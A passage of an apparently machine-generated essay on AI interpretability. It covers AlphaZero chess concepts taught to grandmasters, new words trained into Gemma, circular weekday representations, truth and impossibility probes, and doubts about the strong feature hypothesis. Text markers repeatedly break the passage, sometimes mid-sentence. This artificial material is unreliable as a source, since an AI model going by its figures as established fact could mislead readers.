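| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Each of them improved, but the numbers are small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no control group, since all four studied the solutions. The lesson on one concept, about playing for space with less material, apparently failed completely. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before that lesson and missed it in another afterwards.

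Nobody gave the players a definition. Schut and colleagues write that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and offer "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" as a rough label for one. In the example position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. A player could not learn from the label when to do this.

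Examples can therefore teach a usable concept without a word for it, but they don't show which concept the learner has acquired, just as Paris and Vienna didn't show whether a feature stood for capitals or for European cities. The grandmasters might have learned something more general, such as considering quiet moves before an attack. There is some reason to suspect this, because training the student networks on one concept also improved their play in random positions, though by less. Testing the players on puzzles based on a concept they had not studied would help to settle the question.

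### Coining new words

Referring to something by giving examples is slow. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for machine concepts that lack one, and for human concepts that people want to convey to machines. They argue that new words would also help prevent wishful interpretation. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a unit, now known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept *sentiment* with a subscript M, for machine, would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover.

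Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words because long descriptions are hard to combine, though they largely accept that existing words can describe anything at sufficient length. English speakers can form *houseboat* because they have *house*, and would struggle if they had to describe a house every time. Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will come to share human concepts, since a system that surpasses people may well move further from those concepts.

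Their method adds a new token *w* to a language model's vocabulary, with its own input vector E_w. Training uses prompts *x* that contain the new word, each with a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r, and minimises

average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

by adjusting E_w alone. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the word.

Hewitt and colleagues trained three such words for Google's Gemma. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits on the test prompts with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. The second word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always output 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. With the new word,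 Gemma's guesses varied much more.

These two words teach the model human concepts, while the third was meant to teach people one of the model's own. The researchers had Gemma write several answers to each prompt and score them, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A request for an "extremely" good recipe for tiramisu, with the new word in place of *good*, produced effusive prose. Adding "not" produced a refusal. Training had never included the negated word, but refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-scoring answers. On average, Gemma gave 3.8 out of 5 to answers to requests with "extremely" and 3.2 to answers to requests with "not".

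The new word thus combines with ordinary English, but people still have to read the answers to work out what Gemma's standard of quality is. The word also doesn't show that Gemma already had a single feature for quality, because training, like Hewitt's later search for steering vectors, looks for any vector that produces the desired effect.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) bases the method on the idea that a word's meaning comes from the contexts where it occurs. Its training examples differ sharply from the model's normal behaviour. Gemma-3-4B-IT wrote about 780 words by default, while the examples for a "long text" word averaged 1,512 words and those for a "short text" word averaged 90. People can easily produce such contrasts for length because they already know what they want. For a machine concept that nobody understands, someone first has to find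 examples that differ in that concept and in little else.

### A circle of weekdays

Sometimes the words exist but don't each correspond to a single axis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that need two or more dimensions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months.

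Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations of the days of the week to solve problems such as finding the day four days after Friday. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each following day is about 51.4 degrees further round, which puts Friday at 205.7 degrees. Adding four days adds another 205.7 degrees, for a total of 411.4. That is 51.4 degrees past a full turn, which is Tuesday's position.

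"Day of the week" describes the circle's two coordinates together, but neither axis has a sensible name of its own. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. Rotating the axes would group other days instead.

Points on the circle between two days may also have a meaning, such as a time late on Monday. The 2024 paper reported that the circular representations treat time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. They moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed and measured the effect on the output. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

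In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", tested with 22 different hours, the hour moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. A phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing Wednesday's activation halfway towards Thursday's hardly changed the predicted hour. An equally large push along a direction that lies outside the circle and tracks early and late hours changed it by one to two hours.

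So although "day of the week" and "time of the week" both fit the shape of this structure, only the first is a good name for it. Gupta and colleagues also point to evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculation.

### Falsehood and impossibility

*True* and *false* look like opposite ends of one scale. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from an earlier finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that language models represent truth in two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated. Suppose the activations are

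| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" and the like | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| "Paris is not in Spain" and the like | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on the first row could use the second coordinate, which perfectly separates true from false in that row, but it would then get every negated statement wrong. Only the first coordinate should be called "true". The 2026 paper adds that when the model has learned fewer of the facts, one axis captures less of what a full linear probe can detect.

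An exploratory experiment from August 2026 compared statements that are merely false with statements that are impossible. "Paris is in Spain" is false but could have been true, while "this triangle has four sides" could not. The researcher gave Gemma 3 4B IT five versions of a statement on each of 15 topics: true, false, improbable, nonsensical and impossible. In its answers, the model merged the false and impossible categories, calling 12 of the 15 false statements contradictions.

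The model's activations distinguished impossible statements from merely false ones. A probe for truth scored 0.93 at separating impossible statements from true ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.20 at separating impossible statements from merely false ones, which suggests that it usually placed the merely false ones further from the truth. A separate probe for impossibility, tested on topics it had not seen, scored 1.00 on the same comparison. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, so the model did not represent impossibility as an extreme degree of falsehood.

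The direction for impossibility partly overlapped with the one for nonsense, and SAE features that responded to impossible statements also responded to nonsensical ones, but rarely to ordinary falsehoods. English has no everyday word that covers impossible and nonsensical statements but excludes ordinary falsehoods. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model and a few dozen sentences, and it shows only that the distinction can be decoded. The model's answers did not reflect this distinction, which gives some reason to doubt that the model uses it when classifying statements.

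### Whether every feature has a meaning of its own

People can eventually describe the features in all these cases, whether by a phrase, a shape or a set of examples. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that some of what a network computes with may not be describable in this way. Smith accepts that many directions represent recognisable things, but doubts the "strong feature hypothesis", which holds that a network represents everything it computes with as directions, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both assumptions were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

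One of Smith's examples is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. The counter has a precise job, but its value corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, the passages that activate it most might have nothing visible in common, and only someone who understood the whole procedure could say what it was for. The meaning of a direction may also depend on where the model uses it. In small models, Smith found SAE features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but the passages that activated them most across a large collection of text suggested a narrower meaning.

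One reply is that such features exist even if they are hard to read. Smith agrees, and treats the two assumptions as independent because a network could compute entirely with directions that nobody can describe. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg matched SAE entries across dictionaries without needing to name them first, which is evidence of stable structure. The objection is therefore a problem for a method that judges features by their top examples, but not for the claim that features exist.

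Another researcher's example raises a problem even when every feature is readable. Suppose a model represents *elephant* as 0.8 of *large* plus 0.6 of *grey*. One part of the network looks up facts about elephants and reads the *elephant* direction, where the value is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Another part handles the size of houses as well as animals and reads *large*, where the value is 0.8. An SAE with entries for all three can rebuild the activation from *elephant* alone, or from *large* and *grey*. Using all three values would give a vector twice as long as the real one. The sparsity penalty favours *elephant* alone, so the SAE gives *large* a value of 0, although the model is using a value of 0.8. Critics of the example reply that *elephant* is then only shorthand for its attributes, and that a model with a real concept of an elephant would need a direction that could also represent a small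 pink one.

Smith's other main argument, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. Suppose AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a long search found better positions after it. The reason for the preference may exist only in the search as a whole, with no direction in the activations that represents it. If so, Schut and colleagues' assumption that a concept in the activations explains each choice would be false for some positions, and in those positions there would be no such concept to name.

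Designing an experiment to settle the matter is hard. Smith suggests looking for a structure that clearly has a function in the network but that single directions cannot express, and cites the circle of weekdays as an example. A defender of the hypothesis can answer by allowing two-dimensional features. Smith concedes that a broad enough definition of *feature* would rescue the hypothesis, but the hypothesis becomes harder to test if the definition can expand to fit each new case.
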